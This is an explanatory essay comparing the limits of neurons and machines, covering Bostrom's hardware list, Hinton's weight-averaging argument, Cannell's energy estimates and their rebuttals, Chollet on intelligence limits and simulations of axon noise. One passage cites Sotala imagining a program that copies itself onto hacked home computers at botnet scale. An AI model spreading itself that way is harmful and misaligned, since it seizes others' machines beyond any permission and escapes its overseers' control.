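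Even if humans are near the minimum intelligence needed to start a civilisation, the maximum that neurons can support could be only slightly higher. The argument doesn't establish the size of the gap, though a narrow one would seem like a coincidence, since the minimum and maximum have no obvious connection. The long halt in brain growth doesn't settle the matter either, because fossil skulls would look the same whether our ancestors had reached the fitness optimum or the neural limit. Telling the two apart requires evidence of the disadvantages a larger brain would have had for them.

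## The view that the limits belong to neurons and not to machines

A ceiling on brains made of neurons need not apply to machines. Cochrane and colleagues, who put the human brain within 10 to 20 per cent of its maximum, also believed that silicon computers would keep improving exponentially for a long time. The two beliefs are compatible because their calculation depends on axon speed, synaptic delay and the length of the electrical pulse, and a computer has none of these. They suggested that the next step in evolution might be to adopt silicon as the material for intelligence.

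On this view, the neural limit may be close, but the physical limit is far above it. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, cites an estimate that a one-kilogram computer made of ordinary matter could perform at most 10⁴⁰ operations per second. The earlier estimates for the brain were around 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷. Nobody knows how to build a computer anywhere near that limit, so the comparison shows only that physics allows far more computation than the brain performs.

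### Bostrom's hardware list

The best-known version of the argument is a list in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces. The list gives five advantages of computer hardware, most of which would remove a recognisable constraint on brains.

| Advantage | Brain | Machine | Constraint removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of elements | Neurons fire up to about 200 times per second | Processors run at about 2 billion cycles per second | Time a neuron needs to fire and recover |
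| Speed of internal signals | Up to 120 metres per second | Up to 300 million metres per second | Conduction delay |
| Number of elements | Just under 100 billion neurons | As many as fit in a warehouse, or more | Size of the skull and supply of food |
| Storage | Four or five items in working memory, perhaps a billion bits in long-term memory | Far more, with faster access | Small working memory and slow learning |
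| Reliability and lifespan | Noisy neurons, tiredness within hours, decay within decades | Reliable transistors that do not tire | Channel noise, fatigue and ageing |

Electronic components run about ten million times faster than neurons. Bostrom points out that anything a person does in under a second can involve at most about a hundred steps in sequence, so the brain has to do many things at once. That works well for recognising a face but badly for long calculations in which each step depends on the one before, whereas a machine could do both kinds of task.

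To illustrate the gap in signal speed, Bostrom calculates how large a system could be if a signal had to travel between any two parts and back within 10 milliseconds. A brain could be up to 0.11 cubic metres, and an electronic system up to 6.1 × 10¹⁷ cubic metres, the size of a dwarf planet. The limit for brains would hardly be a restriction, since 0.11 cubic metres is the volume of about 80 human brains. It is so high because Bostrom uses the speed of the fastest axons, which are mostly outside the brain. At 10 metres per second, the limit would be a sphere 5 centimetres wide, much smaller than a human brain. Human brains evidently work without meeting the 10-millisecond standard, so it is useful for comparing materials but isn't a real limit on size.

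A machine can have more elements than a brain because nobody has to give birth to it or hunt for its food. Extra processors speed up a task only if they can share the work, however. Sotala gives the standard formula, known as Amdahl's law. If a fraction f of a task can be divided among n processors, the task runs faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f / n)

If 95 per cent of a task can be divided among processors, a thousand of them finish it about 20 times faster than one, and adding more cannot raise the speedup above 20 times. Sotala adds that a bigger machine can use its extra processors to work on a bigger problem in the same time, for example by considering more options before a decision.

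Storage is the item with the weakest connection to the physics of neurons. A billion bits is far less than one bit per synapse in the brain, so it can only be an estimate of what people retain, not of what the tissue could hold. Bostrom says it is unclear whether anyone fills their long-term memory in a lifetime. He expects more from a larger working memory, which might let a machine grasp relationships that people have to work through piece by piece. But relating items to one another is harder than holding them, because five items form 10 pairs, fifty form 1,225, and the number of possible larger groups grows much faster.

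Single neurons are noisy, so the brain uses several to carry a signal that one reliable component could carry alone. A machine built from reliable parts would need less of this duplication. A digital mind might also avoid fatigue. Sotala describes a proposal to save a copy of the mind while it is rested and return to that copy whenever it tires.

### Copying, editing and pooled learning

Software has advantages that do not depend on speed or size. Nobody can read out a brain's synapses, so every child starts without the knowledge its parents acquired. Sotala notes that a person needs two or three decades before doing productive work, and that raising a child in the United States cost over $200,000. A digital mind could be copied as soon as a computer was available to run it.

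The number of copies would depend on how much computing each one needed. Sotala imagined a program spreading to as many home computers as the largest networks of hacked machines then contained, each a hundred times as powerful as a home computer of 2012. If each copy needed 10¹³ operations per second, these computers could run 12,000 copies. With Coefficient Giving's figure of 10¹⁵, they could run 120.

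Copies make it safer to experiment. Engineers could change copies of a program in thousands of ways, test each version for as long as they liked and delete the failures. They could also make large changes whose intermediate stages would not work, and so escape the local optima that trap evolution. Sotala warns that most of these advantages assume a mind that is easy to understand and modify. That condition is hard for present AI systems to meet, because engineers can alter any number inside one but seldom know what a single number does.

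Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for his work on neural networks, considers shared learning the decisive difference between brains and digital computers. An artificial neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers called weights, which correspond to the strengths of connections between neurons. Training adjusts the weights in small steps. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence*, Hinton (2023) calls computation "mortal" when it relies on the quirks of one piece of hardware, because the knowledge is lost when that hardware dies. Brains compute this way, and one brain can pass its knowledge to another only by teaching, which is slow. Digital computers can run thousands of identical copies of a network, each learning from different data.

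If N copies compute changes d₁ to d_N to the same weight, every copy applies the average, (d₁ + … + d_N) / N. For small steps, this is the change that a single copy would have made after training on all the data. The copies remain identical, and each learns from the data that all the others trained on.

Hinton repeated the argument in June 2026, in a podcast interview reported in Big Technology's *Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton on AI*. According to CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, he said that copies of a model with a trillion connections exchange about a trillion bits when they average their weights. He had always assumed that AI would get smarter by becoming more like the brain, until he realised that digital systems had something "much better than our brains".

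*인공지능 복제본은 정말 즉시 배우고 공유하는가* ("Do AI copies really learn and share instantly?"), an article on the South Korean news site OhmyNews, disputes this. It objects that one copy may need to raise a weight that another needs to lower. Engineers routinely handle this when training large networks by averaging the changes, so that opposite ones cancel out. A better objection is that current chatbots do not learn while they are in use. Their weights stay fixed between versions, and they seem to remember a conversation only because the program keeps its text and refers back to it. Hinton has compared digital copies to 10,000 people who all know whatever any one of them learns. The comparison is fair for training but not for chatbots talking to the public.

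The trillion-bit figure also overstates how much each copy contributes. A copy that has read one page cannot pass on more information about the world than the page contains, no matter how many of its weights change. Pooling is powerful because thousands of copies can read different pages, but it does not make each copy better at drawing conclusions from what it reads. Identical copies also share the same blind spots, unlike a thousand different people.

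### What human brains spend on staying alive

*There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* argues that machines might also escape some of the trade-offs between abilities that Hills and Hertwig described. Its author, a blogger who signs as Kaura, was replying to the technology writer Kevin Kelly's April 2017 article in Wired and to a blog post by Erik Hoel. Kelly asked why human intelligence could not already be at the maximum. Hoel argued that improving a mind at one thing tends to make it worse at others, so specialised programs would outdo any general one.

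Hoel called this a "no free lunch" principle, after a theorem showing that all methods of solving problems perform equally well on average across every possible problem. Most of those problems have no pattern and never arise in practice, so one method can still be better than another at everything people care about.

Kaura accepts that any mind faces trade-offs but argues that human brains make many of them for the sake of abilities an engineered system would not need. A brain has to keep a body alive, reproduce and get on with other people. In a group, being likeable or relying on someone else's intelligence can be more useful than working out the right answer, so evolution favoured some habits of thought that interfere with accurate reasoning. An engineered system could give up these abilities and habits in exchange for better reasoning. It might also adjust its trade-offs from one task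 to the next. A person whose good memory gets in the way of creativity can do little about it, but a program could switch off part of its memory for an hour.

The essay doesn't estimate how much of the brain is devoted to survival and social life. If it were half, using that half for reasoning would double the tissue available for it, and if it were nine tenths, the increase would be tenfold. Either would be a large change for a person but is far smaller than the ten-million-fold gap in Bostrom's list. It is also unclear whether social ability can be separated from other abilities, since Kaura notes that it correlates with general intelligence. The language models behind today's chatbots learn from human writing, so they acquired a great deal of social knowledge along with everything else instead of giving it up in exchange for other abilities.

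### Faster thinking and better thinking

Bostrom uses the term "speed superintelligence" for a mind that does what a human mind does, only much faster. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares estimate the possible speed in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their 2025 book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. They assume that the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times per second, while transistors can switch billions of times per second. Even if the work of one spike required a thousand transistor operations in a row, a machine could think 10,000 times faster than a person.

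They present this as a statement about what physics allows once someone knows which computations to run. It leaves out the work of deciding whether a neuron should fire, though they would be surprised if that took many more than a thousand sequential steps. It also assumes purpose-built circuits. In ordinary chips, fetching a number from memory takes far longer than switching a transistor. Commercial chatbots commonly write tens of words per second, perhaps ten or twenty times as fast as a person talks, but far short of 10,000 times.

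Speed alone would not improve the quality of thought. A capuchin whose brain ran 10,000 times faster could try 10,000 times as many ways of opening a box in the same time, but there is no reason to expect it to discover algebra. Yudkowsky and Soares treat better thinking as a separate gain, and Kaura concedes that processing power alone does not make a system intelligent. All three expect faster processing to make a big difference to a system that can already reason generally.

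Speed can improve the quality of thought somewhat, since a faster mind has more time to search for answers and check them. How much it helps depends on the problem. If the work grows with the square of the problem's size, a mind 10,000 times faster can handle a problem 100 times as large in the same time. If each extra element doubles the work, it can handle only 13 more elements.

Better methods can achieve far more. Finding the shortest route through a set of cities is a standard example of a problem that becomes unmanageable as it grows. Yet *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay on whether such problems limit machines, reports that by 2007 programs that accepted a nearly optimal route had found one through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.05 per cent of the shortest possible. Sotala describes a similar gain in industrial planning, where computers became 43 million times faster at a test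 problem between 1988 and 2003. Better hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000.

These examples support the claim that machines have room to improve, but people devised the methods, and nothing about silicon guaranteed that they would. The hardware argument makes a strong case that machines could think faster than brains and on a larger scale. As for thinking better, it shows only that a machine could run a better method if a person or another machine discovered one.

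A machine also cannot have all of Bostrom's advantages in full at once. Sandberg points out in a paper on very large computers that the faster a system thinks, the longer its internal delays are relative to its thinking. In Bostrom's dwarf-planet computer, a signal can take 10 milliseconds to cross the machine and return. A neuron firing 200 times per second would fire twice in that time, but a processor running at 2 billion cycles per second would complete 20 million cycles. To cut the wait to two cycles, the machine would have to be between 10 and 15 centimetres wide, about the size of a human brain. Such a machine could be ten million times faster than a brain, but not much larger. At that speed, a machine the size of a dwarf planet would have to work more like a population of separate minds that rarely communicate.

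The world outside the machine would also cause delays. Sandberg (2018) includes the slow response of large moving parts among the factors that limit the benefits of faster computing. A machine that thought 10,000 times faster than a chemist would still have to wait just as long for a reaction to finish.

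## The view that machines meet a limit close to ours

Bostrom's list of hardware advantages leaves out energy. Every computer gives off heat as it works, and physics sets a minimum for how much. Jacob Cannell, an AI researcher, has argued that the brain operates close to this minimum and that machines of any familiar kind therefore cannot be much more efficient. Other writers believe that intelligence itself has a maximum and that people are near it, which would limit machines even if they had unlimited energy.

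### The energy needed to erase a bit

A bit is a memory cell that holds either 0 or 1. Erasing it means setting it to 0 whatever it held before. Two possible states become one, which makes the cell more orderly, and the second law of thermodynamics requires the surroundings to become more disorderly by at least as much. They do this by absorbing heat. The physicist Rolf Landauer worked out in 1961 that the minimum is

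E = kT ln 2

where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. At body temperature this comes to about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Physicists first measured the heat from erasing a single bit by tracking a tiny bead as it flipped between two traps made with a laser, as Johnston (2012), in *Wiping data will cost you energy*, reported.

Most computing involves erasure. A machine that adds two eight-bit numbers, keeps an eight-bit answer and discards the originals has erased eight bits. At the thermodynamic limit, the brain could perform about 5 × 10²¹ erasures per second on 16 watts, or more than 30 million for every synapse in the neocortex. A typical synapse receives only about one signal per second, so the brain looks extremely wasteful. Yudkowsky estimated that its efficiency is about a million times below the limit.

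Cannell thinks this comparison uses the wrong minimum. A bit has to survive the random jostling of heat, so something must hold it in place, such as an energy barrier between its two states. If the barrier has height E, heat flips the bit with a probability of roughly e^(−E/kT). At exactly kT ln 2 that is one half, no better than tossing a coin. Each further kT ln 2 halves the risk, so a barrier five times as high gives one error in 32. Computer chips need far fewer errors than that, because they switch about 10¹⁹ times per second. Cannell therefore allows about one electronvolt per bit, or some 50 times Landauer's minimum. (He credits this with an error rate of 10⁻²⁵, which by the formula would take about 1.5 electronvolts, but the difference is too small to affect his argument.)

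Sending a bit along a wire also takes energy. A wire stores electric charge along its whole length, and each change of voltage moves that charge and turns energy into heat. A wire twice as long stores twice as much charge and loses twice as much energy. Axons use energy in a similar way, because ions flow in along the axon during each spike and the cell has to pump them out again.

### Cannell's argument

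In *Brain Efficiency* (2022), Cannell treats a wire as a row of pieces, each about a nanometre long, that pass a bit from one to the next. If each piece uses one electronvolt, sending a bit takes roughly 10⁻¹³ joules per millimetre. Accepting more errors and correcting them afterwards could reduce this to about 10⁻¹⁴. Wires in real chips use amounts in this range, which he takes as support for the model.

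His figures imply that the brain contains about a million kilometres of axons and dendrites, carrying an average of 10 bits per second. At one electronvolt per nanometre, this wiring needs about one watt.

Cannell then estimates the minimum power for synapses. A synapse uses many charged particles to multiply an incoming signal by the strength of the connection. If N particles carry the signal, their number varies by chance by about √N, so the synapse can distinguish only about √N different strengths. Eight-bit precision means 256 strengths, which takes 65,536 particles. Cannell rounds this up to 100,000 and allows about a tenth of an electronvolt for each. At 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synaptic events per second, the minimum is between 0.1 and 1 watt.

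Wires and synapses together therefore need a watt or two. Cannell estimates that the brain uses 10 watts and concludes that it is within about a factor of ten of the limit for its size.

The minimum for synapses depends heavily on their precision. Cannell chose eight bits partly because artificial neural networks need five to eight bits per weight to learn well, but he also cites measurements of about five bits in the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory. Five bits would take only about 1,000 particles, which would lower the minimum by a factor of 64. He accepts that most synapses are less precise than eight bits but expects the most precise ones to dominate the average.

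Cannell uses the same reasoning to explain why brains are slow. He estimates that a machine with as many synapses as a brain, running at a thousand steps per second, would use about 10 watts. Each step uses the same amount of energy, so the machine would need 10 kilowatts at a million steps per second and 10 megawatts at a billion. A designer limited to 10 watts has to choose between a fast machine with a small memory and a slow one with a very large memory. Cannell thinks the slow one is better for learning, because it has room for a lifetime of experience.

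Finally, he argues that the brain needs few steps to think. Like Bostrom, he reckons that a brain can take at most about a hundred steps a second. People can recognise a complicated scene in a second or less, and he considers a hundred steps close to the minimum for doing so. He infers that a superintelligent machine could not think much faster than an artificial brain running on the same hardware at the same clock rate. It could still be much faster than a human brain, since its hardware could be faster.

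### What the critics disputed

In April 2023, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who had once given a talk on Cannell's ideas, offered a prize for checking them, and Cannell matched the money. Critics disputed each of Cannell's estimates of minimum energy.

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, by the pseudonymous writer DaemonicSigil, argues that a machine can recover most of the energy it uses to make a bit reliable. A high energy barrier keeps the bit from flipping by accident. To reset the bit, the machine can lower the barrier slowly, tip the bit into the 0 state and raise the barrier again. Only about kT ln 2 has to end up as heat, however reliable the bit is. Cannell replied that brains and ordinary chips recover none of this energy, and that computers designed to recover it may never be practical at room temperature.

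DaemonicSigil supported the point with a longer calculation in *Time and energy costs to erase a bit*. Cannell objected that it gave the average cost of many erasures instead of the cost of reliably erasing one particular bit. But Landauer's limit is itself a limit on average heat, so this objection does not show that thermodynamics requires the higher figure. Cannell has a stronger case when he says that such machines are hard to build. Similarly, the physicist David Wolpert said in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020) that physicists mostly ignore reversible computation, which avoids erasing information, because they regard it as a non-starter.

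On synapses, DaemonicSigil objected that a machine doesn't have to multiply using large numbers of particles. The thermodynamic minimum for multiplying two eight-bit numbers digitally is about 0.3 electronvolts, while Cannell's method requires at least 6,000. Cannell replied that real digital multipliers contain many switches and wires, take up far more room than a synapse and use at least as much energy.

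The claim about wires fared worst. DaemonicSigil pointed out that moving a bit requires no minimum energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using any. Another critic, spxtr, considered an ordinary 100-metre coaxial cable fed with one watt. About 0.9 watts turns into heat, but the cable can in principle carry 160 billion bits per second. The loss per bit is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per millimetre, well under a hundredth of the lowest figure Cannell allowed. Such a cable is more than two centimetres thick and could not connect the parts of a chip, but it shows that his minimum is not a law of physics for wires in general.

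Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, explained why the model fails even for the wires inside chips. In a wire a tenth of a millimetre long, the voltage rises and falls at almost the same time along the whole length. No piece copies a bit from its neighbour, so there is no reason to count the energy of a copy at every nanometre. On this account, Cannell's figure is similar to the energy real chips use because of the voltages and materials that engineers chose.

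*Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* records that DaemonicSigil, Byrnes and a third critic, Ege Erdil, each won $150. Gietelink Oldenziel, who called himself a layman, said the debate had made him much more sceptical and that the wire model was probably invalid. Cannell agreed that he should have written about limits for "conventional computation".

A participant in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* objected that, even if all of Cannell's numbers are right, he calculated the energy needed to reproduce what each synapse does, and thinking may not require all that activity. Similarly, showing that an abacus uses close to the least energy needed to slide its beads would not establish the least energy needed for addition. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), the physicist Jess Riedel called it very unlikely that the brain's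 computation comes anywhere near Landauer's limit, and he noted that biological systems sometimes use billions of molecules to communicate about five bits.

Cannell replies that engineers and evolution have arrived at similar designs. Artificial neural networks trained on images develop features much like those in the visual cortex, and he sees this as evidence that the brain's methods are close to the best available. The argument resembles Roth's about animals. It is stronger in one way, because chips did not inherit their parts from a common ancestor, but weaker in another, because the designers of neural networks took the basic idea from brains. Evolution also could not have used some good methods because neurons are too slow. For example, a method that took 1,000 steps in a row but far fewer total operations than the brain's would be usable on a chip, but would take a brain about 10 seconds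 per image.

### Efficiency and total power

If Cannell is right about all of it, machines would do at most about ten times as much work per joule as a brain of the same size, but they could still use many more joules. The brain's budget of 10 to 20 watts reflects how much food our ancestors could find, while a machine can draw as much power as its owner will pay for.

An early reader of the essay argued that birds travel a long way on each calorie, but an airliner can burn far more fuel and still be the better way to get from New York to London. Cannell replied that electricity is cheap but not free. He estimated that a human-level AI on the chips of the time would use about a kilowatt, a hundred times his figure for the brain, and that its power and cooling would cost about $2,000 a year. A participant in the prize thread argued that even a machine using a thousand times the brain's power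 would cost less to run than a minimum-wage worker. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, 15 kilowatts costs $1.50 an hour.

Cannell's own speed calculation leads to the same conclusion. Yudkowsky and Soares considered it possible for a machine to think 10,000 times faster than a person. If each step used as much energy as it does in a brain, such a machine would need 100 kilowatts, about as much as ten racks of computers in a data centre. It would need better cooling than blood can provide, but engineers already cool chips that produce far more heat per square centimetre than the brain does.

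Energy does limit how many such machines there could be. Cannell calculated that the world's entire electricity supply could run about 250 million human-level AIs if each needed 20 kilowatts. Efficiency also matters for robots, which have to carry their power supply. It matters much less for a machine that stays in a building and is built to be more intelligent than a person.

Cannell's argument is the best-known physical case that brains are near a limit, but it does not imply that machines will stop near human intelligence, and he does not think they will. He was mainly arguing against the idea that an AI could make itself vastly more efficient within days by rewriting its own software, without new hardware. When a critic summarised his position as a denial that AI could reach extreme superhuman levels, he answered, "I certainly don't believe that." His essay mentions that artificial minds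 could be copied, expanded beyond the size of a human brain and run at much higher speeds.

### No Free Lunch

Kelly asked in Wired why human intelligence could not already be at the maximum. Other physical quantities, such as speed and temperature, have limits, so he saw no reason to assume that intelligence could increase forever.

Kelly is right that people often assume, without arguing for it, that intelligence can go far beyond ours. But a limit can exist and still be far away. The speed of light, for example, is finite but about a million times the speed of an airliner. His question of whether the limit is near our level could also be asked just as well at any other level of intelligence. If chimpanzees had been able to ask it six million years ago, nothing they knew about themselves would have shown that human intelligence was possible.

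Hoel expected a limit because of the No Free Lunch theorem. David Wolpert, the physicist who commented on reversible computing, proved the theorem's best-known versions, one of them with William Macready.

A series of three coin tosses shows why all methods do equally well when every possible problem counts the same. There are eight possible series, and the task is to predict the third toss from the first two. A method that always predicts a repeat of the second toss is right in four of the eight series, and so is a method that always predicts the opposite. Any other method also gets four right, because each opening pair of tosses is followed by heads in one series and tails in another. The same is true of longer series, so even after a thousand heads in a row, half of the possible series continue with tails.

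Nobody expects tails after a thousand heads, because the real world contains patterns, and a method that detects them does better than one that does not. MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), which Yudkowsky wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, illustrates this with a rule devised in the eighteenth century. After M heads and N tails, the rule gives the next toss a probability of heads of

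(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

The estimated probability that the next toss lands heads is one half before any tosses, five sixths after four heads in a row, and 1,001 out of 1,002 after a thousand in a row. If a coin lands heads 73 per cent of the time, the rule gets close to the right answer within a couple of hundred tosses. A specialised method that always assumed 73 per cent would do slightly better with that coin but badly with most others, while the general rule works for a coin with any bias.

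People are more general still. A person shown heads, tails, tails, heads, tails, tails and so on soon spots the repetition, while the rule only gives the proportion of heads, which is a third. Solomonoff induction is at the far end of this scale. It is a mathematical ideal that covers every pattern a computer program could produce and gives the simplest the most weight. No real machine can carry it out in full, but a machine could fall short of it and still be much more general than a person.

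If the theorem ruled out machines more intelligent than people, it would also rule out people more intelligent than octopuses, because averaged over all possible problems, a person does no better than an octopus or a coin toss. Hoel may still be right that real minds face trade-offs, since any mind has limited time and memory. But evidence for those trade-offs has to come from studying actual minds and problems, which the theorem doesn't describe. A general machine could also use specialised programs for tasks that those programs do better, as people use calculators.

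### Chollet's two arguments

François Chollet, who created the widely used neural-network library Keras, also used the theorem in a 2017 essay to argue that AI could not rapidly improve itself without limit. He added that intelligence depends on a body, an upbringing and a culture. He argued that a gifted person raised without other people would not learn to speak, and that people with exceptional IQs do not gain exceptional power over the world. He concluded that a better brain alone would achieve little.

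Yudkowsky agreed that every mind needs some experience but denied that it must need a lot. His main example was AlphaGo Zero, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go. It started with the rules and no human games, and within three days of playing against itself it was far better than any person. Thousands of years of human study had not brought people close to the limit in Go. Yudkowsky saw no strong reason why a machine could not outdo people at scientific reasoning in the same way.

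Go is an unusually favourable case, however. Its rules are exact, so a computer can play out millions of games without contact with the world. To find out whether a drug works, a machine has to wait for patients to take it. Chollet's point about experience therefore still applies in subjects where experience is slow to collect. Yudkowsky's example does refute the broader idea that the best human performance after long effort must be near the best possible.

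In a later social media post, Chollet argued from a definition of intelligence instead of a comparison with individual geniuses. Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* quotes him as calling intelligence "a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". The ratio is how much a mind can learn to do from a given amount of experience. Chollet compared improving it to making a ball rounder rather than making a tower taller. Once the ball is nearly round, further work makes little difference, and he thinks people are already near that point.

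A ratio of this kind has a maximum. Suppose a hidden rule is equally likely to be any of 1,024 possibilities, and a learner can test them with yes-or-no questions. No strategy does better on average than halving the possibilities with each question, which takes ten questions. A learner who needs eleven has almost no room to improve, but one who needs a thousand could become a hundred times more efficient. Chollet's view depends on people being like the learner who needs eleven. Nobody has measured how close people are to the maximum, because for most real problems there is no list of possible rules and no way to work out what a perfect learner would have needed. Even if people learn faster than present machines, both could be far from the maximum.

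The definition also leaves out much of what people usually mean by intelligence. Chollet accepts that machines will have advantages in speed, memory and recall, but counts these separately from intelligence. Two students might learn equally well from each book, while one reads a thousand times faster and forgets nothing. They are equally intelligent by his definition, but the faster reader would soon be able to solve problems the other could not. Even if people are near the maximum ratio, machines could become far more capable than them.

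Chollet answers that people can get most of these advantages from tools such as notebooks and computers. Towell, a blogger, thinks this is the weakest part of Chollet's case. A notebook can store 500 quantities, but a person can keep only about seven items in mind at once, so they may miss a pattern that involves all 500 together. His example is AlphaFold, another Google DeepMind program, which predicts the shape of a protein from the way thousands of its parts affect one another. Biologists had worked on the problem with computers for decades without solving it.

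Storing items is certainly easier than relating them, but people can grasp some patterns across hundreds of quantities, contrary to Towell's claim that such patterns are invisible to them. For example, a lamp might be on whenever an odd number of its 500 switches are up. The positions of 499 switches give no clue about whether the lamp is on, yet a person can hold the whole rule in mind, because "odd" is a single idea, and can check it by counting. People cannot grasp a pattern that has no short description, and protein folding may be partly like that.

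AlphaFold does not contradict Chollet's claim about the ratio, because it learned from a very large number of protein shapes that biologists had already determined. Chollet could also call it one more tool people built. But if a tool can find patterns its makers cannot follow, the limit on human learning no longer restricts what machines can discover.

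## Whether neurons could be smaller or faster

Much of the case that human brains are near the limit of what neurons allow concerns single neurons. If neurons could be smaller, more would fit in the same skull, and if their signals travelled faster, a brain could grow without slowing down. Fox argued that thin axons misfire and that fast axons take up a lot of space. Simulations and measurements of axons show how strict both constraints are.

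### Why thin axons misfire

Suppose an axon has N ion channels, each open with probability p. Then Np of them are open on average, and the actual number typically strays from that average by √(Np(1 − p)). Dividing the typical error by the average gives the relative noise, which White, Rubinstein and Kay set out in *Channel noise in neurons* (2000):

relative noise = √((1 − p) / (Np))

When half the channels are open, the noise is 10 per cent of the current for 100 channels and 1 per cent for 10,000, so cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many channels. The noise is proportionally far larger when most channels are shut. If only 1 per cent are open on average, the noise among 100 channels is about as large as the current. This matters for a travelling spike because the current that carries it forward comes from its leading edge, where few channels have opened yet.

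The number of active channels in the leading edge grows with the diameter to the power 1.5, because the circumference grows in proportion to the diameter and the length of axon the edge covers grows with the square root of the diameter. An axon a tenth as wide has about a thirtieth as many active channels and 5.6 times the relative noise. Each channel also has a larger effect, because current that enters a narrow axon cannot easily flow away along it.

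Electrodes can hardly record from very thin axons, so Aldo Faisal and Simon Laughlin simulated them. In their models, each ion channel opened and closed at random, at rates that match recordings from real channels. *Channel noise limits the minimum diameter of axons* (Faisal and Laughlin, 2002) reports that below a diameter of 0.1 micrometres (a ten-thousandth of a millimetre), a single open channel could set off a spike, and the axon produced more than five false spikes per second. Doubling or halving the density of channels hardly changed this limit.

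They extended the work in 2005 with John White, using models of a squid axon and an axon from the mammalian cortex. According to extracts in BioNumbers' *Diameters of axon above which spontaneous action potentials begin to appear*, false spikes begin at a diameter of 0.2 micrometres in the squid axon and 0.15 in the cortical one. BioNumbers gives the threshold as one false spike every 50 seconds, so they are still rare at that point. The rate rises exponentially as the axon gets thinner, and below 0.08 to 0.1 micrometres the false spikes drown out the real ones.

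In *Stochastic Simulations on the Reliability of Action Potential Propagation in Thin Axons*, Faisal and Laughlin (2007) fed the same ten-second input 60 times into a model axon 0.2 micrometres wide and 2 millimetres long, so any difference between runs had to come from the ion channels. About one false spike appeared per second. The typical timing error of the real spikes grew from 0.38 milliseconds where they began to about 0.6 milliseconds at the far end. Some spikes jumped several hundred micrometres ahead to where channels were already open by chance. Spikes from the same input could also split into groups that arrived several milliseconds apart. Spikes rarely died out, though, and in separate runs with single spikes, fewer than one in a hundred failed to arrive, even in the thinnest axons.

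The timing errors reduced the information each spike carried from about 3.5 bits at the start of the axon to 2.6 bits at the end. Faisal and Laughlin infer that a receiving neuron cannot detect whether two spikes coincide to better than 2 or 3 milliseconds, and they put the margin at 5 to 10 milliseconds for fibres a centimetre long.

### How close real axons come to the limit

The thinnest known axons are at the simulated limit, but typical axons are two or three times as wide. Axons wider than half a micrometre are reliable in the simulations. The median axon in human white matter is 0.6 to 1 micrometre wide, according to *Resilience of compound action potential peaks to high‐frequency firing*, a study of the mouse optic nerve. So channel noise is mainly a problem for the local wiring of grey matter.

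| Diameter (micrometres) | Axons of this width |
|---|---|
| 0.08–0.1 | False spikes make simulated axons useless |
| 0.1 | Thinnest known nerve fibres |
| 0.15 | False spikes begin in simulated mammalian axons |
| 0.2 | Average for the parallel fibres of the cerebellum |
| 0.3 | Average for the local branches of excitatory neurons in the cortex |
| 0.5 | Simulated axons become reliable |
| 0.6–1 | Median for human white matter |

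Some axons are thinner in places than the simulated limit of 0.1 micrometres. Griswold, Suga and colleagues (2024), in *Membrane mechanics dictate axonal pearls-on-a-string morphology and function*, found that bare axons in the mouse brain look like strings of pearls, not the roughly even cylinders anatomists had long drawn. Swellings about 0.2 micrometres wide alternate with stretches of only 0.06. The simulations assumed an axon of even width, and the swellings may hold enough membrane and channels to steady the thin stretches between them. Brunner, Arszovszki and colleagues (2024), in *Axons compensate for biophysical constraints of variable size*, report that axons offset the electrical effects of their uneven width, which keeps their spikes alike. The simulated limit is therefore a better guide to an axon's average width than to its narrowest point.

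Cell bodies also have a minimum size, which Faisal and Laughlin put at about 3 micrometres. *The effect of cell size and channel density on neuronal information encoding*, another simulation study, found more than 10 false spikes per second in compartments less than 5 micrometres across, and 30 in those below 2. Compartments this small also lack room for the mitochondria they would need to supply energy for their spikes. Many birds have smaller and more densely packed neurons than most mammals, so mammalian neurons in general are not as small as they could be.

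### What would move the limit

A different kind of channel could reduce the noise. Four times as many channels, each passing a quarter of the current, would halve the relative noise without changing the total current. But they would have to differ a lot from any known channel. Faisal and Laughlin varied the current per channel, the density of channels and the electrical properties of the membrane by 50 per cent in either direction. Each time, either the noise effects remained or the axon stopped working.

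Faisal and Laughlin predict that cooling would make axons noisier, although it reduces noise in much electronic equipment. An ion channel that opens by chance stays open longer when cold and lets in more charge. Warming should reduce the noise, but the human brain is already within several degrees of the temperature at which its proteins begin to fail.

Neurons can also correct errors by comparing signals. If two axons each produce five false spikes per second, their false spikes come within 3 milliseconds of each other only about once every seven seconds. A cell that responds only to such pairs would ignore nearly all the false spikes. Two axons 0.1 micrometres wide together take up half the space of one that is 0.2 micrometres wide.

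Laughlin and Sejnowski (2003), in *Communication in Neuronal Networks*, argue that brains save energy by dividing information among many noisy neurons. Doubling the signal-to-noise ratio of a single neuron takes four times as many channels and four times the energy. If Laughlin and Sejnowski are right, the noisiness of single neurons is partly a sign of efficiency. A brain can be more reliable than its individual neurons, so an axon slightly too thin to be reliable may still be useful.

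### Why fast axons take up so much room

In a bare axon, the distance a spike's current spreads ahead and the spike's speed both grow with the square root of the axon's diameter. If an axon 0.3 micrometres wide conducts at half a metre per second, it would need to be 1.2 micrometres wide, with 16 times the cross-section, to conduct at one metre per second.

Thicker myelinated axons have gaps in their myelin that are further apart, but a spike takes about the same time to get from one gap to the next, so speed is roughly proportional to diameter. A common rule of thumb is 6 metres per second for each micrometre of diameter, including the myelin. Doubling a fibre's diameter from 1 to 2 micrometres would then raise its speed from 6 to 12 metres per second but quadruple its cross-section.

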